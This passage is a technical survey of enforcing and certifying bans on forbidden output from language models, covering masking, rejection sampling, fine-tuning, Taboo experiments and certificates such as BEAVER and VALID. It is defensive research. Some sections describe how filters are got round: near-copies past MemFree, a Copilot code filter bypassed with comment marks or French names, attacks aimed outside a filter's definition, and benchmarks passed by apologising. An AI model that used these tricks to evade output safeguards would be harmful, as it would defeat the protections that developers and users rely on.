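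Kim and colleagues' paper on guaranteed generation, which uses the ban on "bad", gives a more natural example. If a developer bans "malaria", a masked model can still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", and the obvious next word is then blocked. Conditioning on the whole response being free of the word would make that opening less likely.

Melcer and colleagues show how badly masking can damage text, using lipograms, which are texts that avoid a chosen letter. They gave Mistral 7B five simple tasks and banned each vowel in turn, for a total of 25 prompts. Masking enforced every ban, but the model often misspelled words to avoid the banned letter. In instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i", it wrote "unches" for "inches". In other answers it used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned Latin ones. Human raters gave masked text an average quality score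 of 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for text with no ban enforced.

The paper's own method goes back a random distance after an error, usually to a recent point where the model had several plausible options. Its text scored 4.52, and it ran the model about 4.2 times for each token in the final output. A method that always restarted from the beginning, excluding drafts that had already failed, needed 321 runs per token and often produced only a word or two before reaching its limit. The samples are small, and each text had a single rater, but the misspellings are easy to see in the examples.

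Banning a single letter is an extreme case because it rules out a large share of all words. Masking a token that is already rare changes very little. If the mask removes at most 0.1% of probability in total over any response, the formula above shows that the probability of every allowed response stays within about 0.1% of its correct value. Fine-tuning that makes a forbidden token rare therefore reduces the distortion from masking it, although the fine-tuning can itself distort the text.

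### Correcting the distortion

Ahmed and colleagues explain that to sample from left to right, conditional on a clean response, a decoder needs the probability that the rest of the response will be clean after each possible next token. Decoders don't calculate this exactly because it would mean adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of continuations, even for simple constraints.

One way around this is to generate many responses in parallel. Dang and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo. After each masked step, the method weights each partial text by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, then resamples the texts in proportion to their weights. In the A/B example, 1,000 partial texts start as about 500 of each. Once the mask has blocked "bad", the texts that start with A have a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1, so resampling leaves about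 91 that start with A. The result approaches the correct distribution as the number of texts grows. With few texts, resampling can come too late, after masking has led to awkward openings in most of them.

Rejection sampling is already exact, and the decoder can reduce the compute it needs by using information from earlier drafts. In Parys, Vaidya and colleagues' *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), the decoder keeps a tree of the invalid continuations it has found, with their probabilities, and subtracts those probabilities when it samples later drafts. After one draft that begins with A, it has recorded that 90% of what follows A is forbidden. It lowers the probability of A from 50% to 9% for the next draft, and in this small example it never rejects another draft.

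Every accepted response follows the correct distribution exactly, even when the tree is incomplete. In tests that generated input files for a database program, an older adaptive method still rejected more than 99% of drafts after 1,000 attempts, while the new one rejected 70% to 95% after 100. But each tree works for only one prompt, so a chatbot that answers each question once would benefit only when it had to retry.

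### The ideal distribution and a limit on training

Kim and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning could produce the correct distribution directly, so that no checking or retrying would be necessary. Let *a*(*y*) be the original model's probability for a response *y*, and let *b*(*y*) be 1 if the predicate allows *y* and 0 if it doesn't. Their ideal distribution is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,a(y)\,b(y), \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,b(y)$$

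The distribution *g* gives every forbidden response zero probability and scales up the rest by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the original model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes came from South America than that they came from Africa, so is *g*, provided that both sentences are allowed. Among all distributions that exclude the forbidden responses, *g* is also the closest to the original model *a*, as measured by KL(*g*‖*a*), which equals −log *Z*.

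They then prove that, unless P = NP, in some cases no efficient autoregressive model, one that writes token by token, matches *g*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

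The proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. The predicate allows the text only if the solution is right, which a program can check quickly. Under *g*, every text therefore starts with a puzzle that has a solution. If an efficient model matched *g*, one could test whether a puzzle has a solution by computing the probability that the model gives to that puzzle as an opening. The probability would be positive exactly when a solution exists. This would quickly solve one of the hardest problems in NP, so P would equal NP.

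The theorem allows an efficient model to avoid a token. A decoder that masks "bad" at every step is efficient and never produces it, and the same is true of a model that answers every prompt with "Hello". Both fail to match *g*, because masking distorts the allowed text and the constant answer discards nearly all of it. In the proof, matching *g* is hard because the model must determine whether an acceptable ending exists while it is still writing the puzzle.

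The theorem is also only a worst-case result. It shows that some models and predicates are impossible to match, but not that a ban on a single token is one of them. Kim and colleagues know of no way to match *g* for the word "bad" with a neural model and doubt that one exists, but they don't prove it. Older language models that choose each word from the previous few can match *g* exactly when combined with an automaton in a standard way. An unmasked softmax model fails simply because it never gives the banned token zero probability, but the theorem shows that even a model with exact zeros can't always match *g*.

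### How fine-tuning makes rejection cheaper

Fine-tuning can still get close to *g*, and rejection sampling can remove whatever violations remain. Kim and colleagues call this combination GUARD. They train a model *a*′ to approximate *g*, draw responses from *a*′, and return the first one that the predicate allows. If *g*′ is the distribution of these accepted responses and *R* is the share of drafts accepted, then

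$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log R$$

The first term on the right measures how far the accepted responses are from the ideal, and −log *R* increases as the system rejects more drafts. Neither can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side limits both. If KL(*g*‖*a*′) is 0.1, for example, the system accepts at least *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%, of drafts.

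The A/B example shows why the kind of fine-tuning matters. Suppose one fine-tuned model has learned to write "bad" after A only 10% of the time, but still starts with A half the time. Another has also learned to start with A only 10% of the time. If A and B each have just one allowed continuation, the terms of the identity are:

| Model that writes the drafts | Drafts accepted | Accepted responses that start with A | KL(*g*‖*g*′) | −log *R* |
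|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% | 0 | 0.598 |
| Trained only at the banned word | 95% | 47.4% | 0.347 | 0.051 |
| Trained on the whole response | 99% | 9.1% | 0 | 0.010 |

Training only at the banned word reduces the compute needed for rejection sampling but distorts the output nearly as much as a mask does, and rejection sampling can't correct that distortion. Methods such as FTPO and TLPO could have this effect because they train at the point where the forbidden text begins, although changes to shared weights may also affect earlier tokens.

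In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues required Google's Gemma 2B to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text. Only 0.23% of the original model's drafts did so. After training, 41.6% did, and the accepted texts stayed close to *g*. Telling the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate a lot, but the word then tended to appear near the start and the texts were less varied.

This experiment required a word instead of banning one, and the possible gain from training is different for a ban. If 95% of drafts already pass, even perfect training could save only about one draft in 20. The gain is larger for long responses. In the earlier example, with a 1% violation rate per token, cutting that rate to 0.1% would reduce the average number of drafts needed from 152 to about 1.6. Kim and colleagues expect that a model would need a huge number of clean examples to learn such a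 ban by imitation, because none of the examples contains the mistake. Penalising violations directly, as unlikelihood training does, might take fewer examples.

### A direct comparison with the game Taboo

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used the game Taboo to test several ways of enforcing a word ban. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card, and other players try to guess the target. The researchers used 194 Italian cards, asked for descriptions of up to 30 words, and also counted words with the same root as a forbidden word as violations.

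They tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the latter with and without written reasoning before its answer. A description complied if it contained no forbidden or related word and didn't give away the target itself:

| Method | Gemma | gpt-oss, no reasoning | gpt-oss, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Rule in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
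| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | – | – |

Gemma's remaining failures under masking and backtracking were all descriptions that used the target word. The decoder banned only the words listed on the card, and the prompt didn't forbid the target either. Adding the target to the list would have prevented these failures. The same omission explains most of gpt-oss's poor results. Without reasoning, gpt-oss used the target word on 17.5% of cards under either decoding method. The rate was 12.9% with no rule, so blocking the obvious clues may have made the model more likely to say the target.

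Prompting did better than either decoding method for gpt-oss with reasoning, probably because the model could plan a description around the forbidden words. The prompted model gave away the target on 2.1% of cards, compared with 7.7% under masking and 12.4% under backtracking. Masking enforced the ban better, allowing no forbidden words, while the prompted model used one on 1.0% of cards and a related word on 0.5%. Backtracking had the same two rates as prompting, so the backtracking program must have missed some matches.

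Masking also blocked many harmless words. It covered any token that could start a forbidden word or root, or that started with one. One card banned the exclamation "per la miseria", and the program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. It masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the start of the word for "width". Backtracking avoided this because it checked only complete words.

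Feature steering acts on the model's hidden state. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the hidden state into more interpretable features, identified the feature most associated with each forbidden word. The program then pushed the hidden state away from those features at every step. Like fine-tuning, this changes the logits without setting any to minus infinity, and 31.4% of descriptions still contained a forbidden word. The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair because the model in this test had not been told which words to avoid.

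The strict methods did not make the descriptions less useful. Human players guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under decoding constraints, 31.0% of those written with steering and 23.4% of those written from a prompt. Only eight people took part, so the exact differences are uncertain. Blocking words had a side effect, as it had in the lipograms. About 6% of the constrained descriptions slipped into another language, compared with 45% of the steered ones and none of the prompted ones.

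### When the rule is missing or the software fails

A decoder rule works only in programs that apply it. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can load them into a program with no mask. In Candussio and colleagues' experiment, the weights were the same in every row of the table, but Gemma complied on 98.5% of cards with the mask and on 34.0% with neither a mask nor an instruction. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so published copies keep its effects, although users can train the model further to undo them. A company that serves a model only through its own website or API can keep the rule in place for every user.

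Even then, the company has to run the software correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that affected its Claude models for several weeks. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to some servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so a few users who asked questions in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

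Anthropic attributes the wrong-script characters entirely to its infrastructure. Training had made them rare, but a fault in the calculations that generate text brought them back. The same weights may therefore have different violation rates on different servers. Masking Thai tokens would have kept them out if the decoder had applied the mask after the faulty step, but a company with Thai users can't mask them in every conversation.

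Another fault from the same weeks affected the decoder's own cut-off. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround for an earlier, related problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround.

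Such a bug could defeat a ban that relies on fine-tuning alone. If the model gives a comma a 99% probability and a dash 1%, greedy decoding should pick the comma, but if the software drops the comma, it picks the dash. A working mask would still exclude the dash, but the mask's code can also fail. A developer can add a separate program that searches the finished text, like the filter for "purple", and catches violations whichever step caused them. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

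## Proving a bound on forbidden output

Masks and filters enforce a ban only where the software that applies them is running. A developer who publishes a model's weights, or wants to serve a fine-tuned model without a filter, needs evidence about the weights themselves. Testing can estimate the probability of forbidden output, but the estimate may be off by chance. A certificate is a proved bound on that probability under stated assumptions.

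### What a guarantee must contain

A certificate needs a decidable predicate, one that a program can always evaluate in finite time. A search for "purple" qualifies, but no program can determine for every piece of code whether running it would delete files, so a ban on such code does not.

Decidability limits filters as well as proofs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study models that can produce any finite text, such as a softmax model without a length limit. They prove that a program can block every forbidden text and pass every allowed one if and only if the predicate defining the ban is decidable. If the ban is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many allowed ones. A length limit makes every ban decidable in principle, since the forbidden texts would fit in a finite list, but it may be that nobody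 knows how to write that list. The theorem sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in practice. Developers usually replace an undecidable or vague ban with a program that approximates it, and the certificate then covers only what that program detects.

The certificate must also state the prompts, the decoder settings, the maximum length and the bound itself. It must list its assumptions too, such as that the server runs the weights the developer checked and calculates the token probabilities correctly. An error in calculating these probabilities caused the stray Thai characters in output from Anthropic's models.

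Let *v*(*x*) be the probability that a response to prompt *x* breaks the ban. The weakest useful guarantee covers one prompt, *x*₀:

$$v(x_0)\le\varepsilon$$

A stronger one covers most prompts from some distribution *D*, such as a company's customer traffic:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[v(x)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\eta$$

If the developer checks only a sample of prompts, this holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The strongest guarantee covers every prompt anyone could write:

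$$v(x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x$$

Only this last version protects against an attacker who chooses the prompt, because the distributional version allows the model to fail every time on a fraction η of prompts.

### Searching the tree of responses

For a single prompt, a program can bound *v*(*x*) without drawing random samples. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the exact probability of each branch. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised, search this tree as follows:

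1. Start with an empty response. It has a probability of 1 and is unresolved.
2. Pick the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
3. If that response is unfinished, run the model once and replace the branch with one new branch for each possible next token.
4. If the response is finished, apply the predicate and count the branch's probability as allowed or forbidden.
5. Repeat until no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the compute budget runs out.

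The new branches in step 3 divide the old branch's probability among them, so the allowed, forbidden and unresolved totals always add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28. The probability of compliance is then at least 0.70, if every unresolved response is forbidden, and at most 0.98, if every one is allowed. The violation rate is therefore between 2% and 30%. These bounds are valid whenever the program stops, and running it longer can only tighten them.

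In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the predicate forbids any response containing "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The model starts its response with "ls" 60% of the time, "rm" 12% and "chmod" 5%. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search ends after eight runs of the model, with 0.58 of the probability allowed, 0.09 forbidden and 0.33 unresolved. Some of those runs are unnecessary, because a response that starts with "rm" or "chmod" is forbidden whatever follows. If the program also applies the predicate to unfinished responses, it can count both branches as forbidden immediately, which saves three runs and lowers the upper bound on compliance from 0.91 to 0.83.

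Expanding the most likely unfinished response first is the best possible order for reaching a given tolerance, because any search of this kind has to expand every unfinished response whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and this one expands no others. To save memory, the program drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay valid.

### What the search found

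Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, a privacy task, a response broke the rule if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive, so the rule was an ordinary ban on strings. In the second, the model completed computer code, and pattern-matching rules flagged insecure lines. In the third, the model continued provocative sentences, and a classifier scored the text for toxicity. Each task had 300 prompts, all with a system prompt written to encourage violations. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

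The researchers called a prompt "risky" if the search proved a violation rate above 10%, and "safe" if it proved a rate of 10% or less. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
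| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The paper reports that, for toxicity, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. For insecure code the ratio was 1.2. For email addresses the two methods agreed almost exactly, although sampling needed about 13 times as many runs of the model.

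The rival method used an unusual kind of sampling. It drew responses at random, then added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds were as certain as BEAVER's. Repeated responses did not improve those bounds, and the method counted only the complete responses it drew, whereas BEAVER could count every response that shared a toxic opening at once. That difference probably explains much of the 7.6-fold gain. A developer who accepts 95% confidence can often do far less work, since seven toxic answers in a random sample of ten are enough to show at that confidence that the rate is above 10%.

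### Why small bounds are expensive

A 10% violation rate is a very lenient standard for a ban. To prove a rate below one in a million, the search would have to show that outputs accounting for all but a millionth of the probability are allowed. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved branch, not their total, so it doesn't ensure this. An unresolved total of 0.28 could consist of 280 branches with a probability of 0.001 each.

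Wadhwa and colleagues measured how many model runs the search needed for Qwen3-4B on the insecure code task. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search left 39% of the probability unresolved after about 219 runs per prompt. At 0.001 it left 25% after 1,161 runs, and at 0.0001 it left 15% after 6,126. If the last step's trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to one in a million would take roughly 10²² runs per prompt.

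Long responses make this worse because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token of the likeliest response has a probability of 80%, a 32-token response has a probability of about 0.08%. This is below a tolerance of 0.1%, so the search would stop before finishing the response. At 500 tokens, the probability is about 4×10⁻⁴⁹.

Refusals can be especially hard to certify as safe because a model can word them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning first, and ran the search on the answers that followed. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request. The search proved only one of these answer distributions safe and left most undecided, because each wording of the refusal was too unlikely for the search to resolve.

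A narrower decoder leaves fewer prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B, 144 of the 300 code prompts were undecided at temperature 1, but only nine were at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. Greedy decoding left none undecided because it allows just one response per prompt. However, each result applies only to the decoder that the researchers checked. Greedy decoding made 215 prompts safe, compared with 53 under the original settings. The proof is exact, but the probabilities it relies on varied slightly between runs on the same server, enough to change the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts.

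*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) bounds the probability that a model reproduces a training text almost word for word. Its basic method also yields an upper bound, but according to the paper, this bound is often too loose to be useful.

### Proving danger but not safety

Proving by search that a violation is possible takes much less computation than proving that violations are rare, because the first requires only one forbidden response with a known probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that looks only for such responses.

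The method first collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours branches that are fairly probable and whose hidden states point in that direction. Whenever a branch produces a banned string, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total. The bound holds even if the direction is misleading, because the total includes only probabilities that the model assigns to forbidden responses. A poor direction only means that the search finds fewer of these responses.

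In one experiment, the team asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive and banned three chemical names. Ordinary sampling, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, found no violation at any temperature. At temperature 1, with top-k at 10, the team used the search to prove that the violation rate was at least 2×10⁻¹⁴. With the same settings, the 95% confidence interval from sampling extended up to 26%, because 1,000 tokens covered only about a dozen answers. The true rate could therefore lie anywhere across 13 orders of magnitude.

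The proved minimum fell as the temperature decreased, to 8×10⁻²³ at 0.6 and zero at 0.2. The zero means only that the search found no violations. It doesn't prove that violations were impossible, because zero is a valid lower bound for any model. Nazeri and colleagues don't add up the probabilities of allowed responses, so their method gives no upper bound on harm and can't certify a prompt as safe.

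Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. With a threshold of 10%, it certified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma 3 12B as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. For much rarer violations, however, a search aimed at harm has an advantage, because BEAVER with a tolerance of 0.001 would never explore an unfinished branch with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. A developer who suspects that fine-tuning has left some trace of a banned word could use the targeted search to find it.

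### From one prompt to many

BEAVER's results for single prompts can support a guarantee about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from several thousand combinations of a request and an adversarial system prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER certified 155 of the code prompts as risky. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives 95% confidence that at least 46% of the distribution is risky.

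The same calculation works for safety, provided that undecided prompts don't count as safe. Qwen3-4B had 142 safe prompts on the toxicity task, so at least about 41% of the task's prompt distribution meets the 10% limit. Like any result from sampled prompts, this doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

Checking every prompt is possible only if there are few of them. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) used a similar tree search on a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model takes six features of the part as input, so there are only 7,840 possible inputs. One version got every test example right but assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding would never choose. A developer could certify such a model for all inputs by checking each one. As Spieker and colleagues point out, finding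 no violations isn't enough, because there may be some in the branches that the search discarded. The developer would have to count those branches as violations too.

A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so a guarantee for all of them requires an argument that doesn't depend on the prompt.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found such an argument for systems that should stay on one subject, such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, adds a second, smaller language model called the guide, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model, *L*, writes a response *y* to the prompt *x*. The guide, *G*, then calculates how likely it would have been to write *y* without any prompt.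 If *y* has *N* tokens, the system accepts it only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$$

where the developer chooses *k*. If the system rejects the response, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Rearranging the rule shows that the system can accept *y* only when

$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$$

Each attempt produces *y* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*), and there are at most *T* attempts. If *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the whole system returns *y*, then

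$$M(y\mid x)\le T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y)$$

If the rule rejects *y*, the system never returns it for that prompt, so the bound also holds. The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*, so the bound applies to every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised.

Suppose *k* = 3, *T* = 1 and the response has 20 tokens. If the guide gives the tokens an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, the bound is 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or roughly 7×10⁻⁴³. If their average probability is 2⁻², or 25%, the formula gives 2²⁰. This is above 1, so it places no limit on the response, as it should for text on the permitted subject. (These are geometric averages.)

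Under this rule, an attack can fail because it makes the requested sentence too likely. A prompt that says "Repeat after me" makes the sentence very likely under the main model but leaves the guide's probability unchanged, so the ratio rises and the system may reject the sentence. To get it accepted, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the sentence less likely, ideally one that puts its probability right at the limit.

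### Why the bound is not zero

The guide is a softmax model, so it gives every text a positive probability, and the bound is positive too. The bound shows that a response is nearly impossible only if the guide gives that response an extremely low probability. A guide trained on data that included tax advice would give a weaker bound for tax advice.

The bound also applies to each response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that answers ten requests a second and should produce at most one forbidden response a year. At 315 million requests a year, any single forbidden response would then be expected less than once a year. But if 1,000 different forbidden responses each had that probability, the service could produce about 315 of them a year. The researchers acknowledge that adding up the bounds over the whole forbidden set is intractable, so they use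 the worst case instead and estimate it from a finite list of off-topic texts.

The probability that VALID returns any forbidden response of *N* tokens is at most *T* · 2<sup>*kN*</sup> times the guide's total probability for such responses. If that total is one in a million for 100-token responses that contain a dash, and *k* and *T* are both 1, the bound is about 10²⁴, which is useless because it is far above 1. Masking the dash in the guide would make the bound exactly zero, but the system would then reject every response with a dash, as a text search does. VALID is therefore better suited to keeping a chatbot on its subject than to banning punctuation.

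### Measured bounds and lost answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. Their guides had 34 to 184 million parameters, and the main models had 2 or 8 billion. When they set *k* to reject 10% of texts on the permitted subject, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic texts in all three tests. In the medical test, the bound for the median off-topic text was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the main model gave that text on an ordinary prompt.

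A stricter limit costs more good answers. To keep the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic text on their list, the medical system had to reject about 15% of suitable texts with a single attempt. The researchers also measured how often the main model answered a medical benchmark question correctly and the system accepted the correct answer:

| Limit on each listed off-topic text | Correct and accepted |
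|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

More attempts can recover some of the lost answers. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, *T*, so allowing ten attempts instead of one makes it ten times weaker.

The guide also makes mistakes because it doesn't take the prompt into account. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guide may accept this answer because the same words appear in its training data in answers about tax returns. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a correct statement from its opposite. Even when VALID keeps an answer on a permitted subject, it can't ensure that the advice is good.

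### Certificates for weights and for systems

BEAVER's bounds, like those of Nazeri and colleagues, apply to the fine-tuned weights by themselves. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, and the result doesn't depend on a filter that a user might remove. VALID certifies the main model and its guide together, so someone who runs the main model without the guide has no guarantee. Its bound doesn't depend on the main model, so fine-tuning that model doesn't change the bound. Fine-tuning can still make the system more useful, because a model that stays on the subject has fewer answers rejected.

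Two other certificates also cover systems. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a learned classifier to check each claim as the model writes it, and the decoder rewrites any claim that the classifier flags as unsafe. The developer runs the system on a sample of prompts and calculates an upper bound on its average risk score. If every score is zero, the bound follows the rule of three. The bound applies only to the classifier's scores on similar prompts, so it does not cover harm that the classifier misses or new kinds of attack.

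*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the characters in a prompt. The certificate assumes that changing at least a set number of characters in an attacker's added text nearly always disables the attack. This assumption is plausible for the strings of odd characters that automated searches produce, but an attack written in plain sentences may still work after some of its letters are changed.

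| Certificate | What it covers | Prompts | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Weights and a stated decoder | One, or a sampled distribution | Violation rate, from both sides |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Weights and a stated decoder | One | Violation rate, from below only |
| Emde and colleagues | Main model with guide | All | Each response separately, from above |
| Kang and colleagues | Model with classifier and rewriting | A sampled distribution | Average classifier score, from above |
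| Mask or exact text filter | Model with added software | All | Violation rate of zero |

None of these methods proves an upper bound, for every prompt, on how often a fine-tuned chatbot produces forbidden output when its weights are the only safeguard. The closest result is the proof that certain tokens can never rank first. It covers all prompts but only greedy decoding, and such tokens are very rare. After any further fine-tuning, a developer has to run BEAVER again, because its bounds come from the old model's probabilities. VALID's bound still holds after any change to the main model, as long as the guide, *k* and *T* stay the same.

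## From banned words to banned meanings

A decoder or text filter can enforce a ban on a string perfectly, but the string is often only a proxy for what the developer wants to prevent. Developers ban slurs to prevent abuse, and they block copied passages to protect private or copyrighted text. If the model can convey the same thing in other words, the system can obey the rule in every response and still not achieve the developer's goal.

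### Copies that pass an exact filter

Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a decoder called MemFree to stop this. Before adding a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero and picks another. MemFree stores the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one. In tests on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, the list held every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

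MemFree blocked every listed sequence, but the models still produced near-copies. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the original text. Changing one token in ten is enough to satisfy the rule, so a 50-token passage can still match the original in 45 places. When the researchers prompted the models with passages from the training data, MemFree made the continuations less similar to the originals, but average similarity was still around 0.6 for every model size, where 1 is an exact match.

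GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. It offered an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. But when each line of the prompt started with a comment mark, it wrote out the whole function as comments. It also completed the function when the prompt used French variable names.

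A looser test for copying catches more copies, but someone has to choose the threshold. Counting any continuation with a similarity above 0.75 as a copy revealed up to twice as many copies as exact matching. Ippolito and colleagues warn that this threshold probably misses some copies and flags some text that a person wouldn't call copied.

### Other spellings and word forms

Bans on single words have the same problem. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate from English into Czech while avoiding words listed after the source sentence. It left out 91% of the banned words in their exact form. But 25% of the banned words appeared in a different form, usually with another grammatical ending, so the model avoided both the word and its variants only about two-thirds of the time. In one sentence with eight banned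 words, four appeared with new endings and a fifth with a variant spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi".

The researchers then trained a model on word stems instead of exact forms. This narrowed the gap between the two counts, but only because the model avoided banned words less often. The share of banned words that appeared in any form rose from 34% to 39%, and translation quality fell.

People also sometimes use related forms of forbidden words. In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues collected 39 descriptions from human players speaking spontaneously. Of these, 97.4% avoided the exact forbidden words, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms. The masking program covered related forms too, but this required blocking an average of 469 tokens per card.

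### The working definition of harm

Kim and colleagues, who devised the Purple Problem, separate defining harmful output from enforcing that definition. Let *H* be the set of harmful outputs and *P* the set that the predicate forbids. A perfect filter removes everything in *P*, but it still lets through outputs that are in *H* but not in *P*, and wrongly blocks those that are in *P* but not in *H*. An attacker who knows the filter can aim for harmful outputs outside *P*.

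Benchmarks can hide this gap. DecodingTrust, a widely used benchmark, measures toxicity with an automatic scoring service called Perspective API. When Kim and colleagues filtered outputs with the same service, measured toxicity fell to zero in all five models they tested, from a high of 92.1%. This was bound to happen because the filter and the test used the same definition of toxicity, and the score doesn't count toxic text that the service fails to recognise. Some other benchmarks count an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model could pass by apologising before it gives harmful instructions.

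### What no program can decide

For some meanings, no predicate can be right every time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments for this in *LLM Censorship*. The first is about models that write code.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would ever delete the user's files. For any program *A*, we can write a program *B* that simulates *A* without touching the user's files and then, if *A* finishes, deletes them. *B* deletes files exactly when *A* finishes, so a checker that worked on every program could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Malicious behaviour is such a property, so no program can identify all malicious code without error.

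Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Like Amer and colleagues' theorem about filters, it sets no minimum error rate in practice, and it doesn't cover insults or other text that isn't a program.

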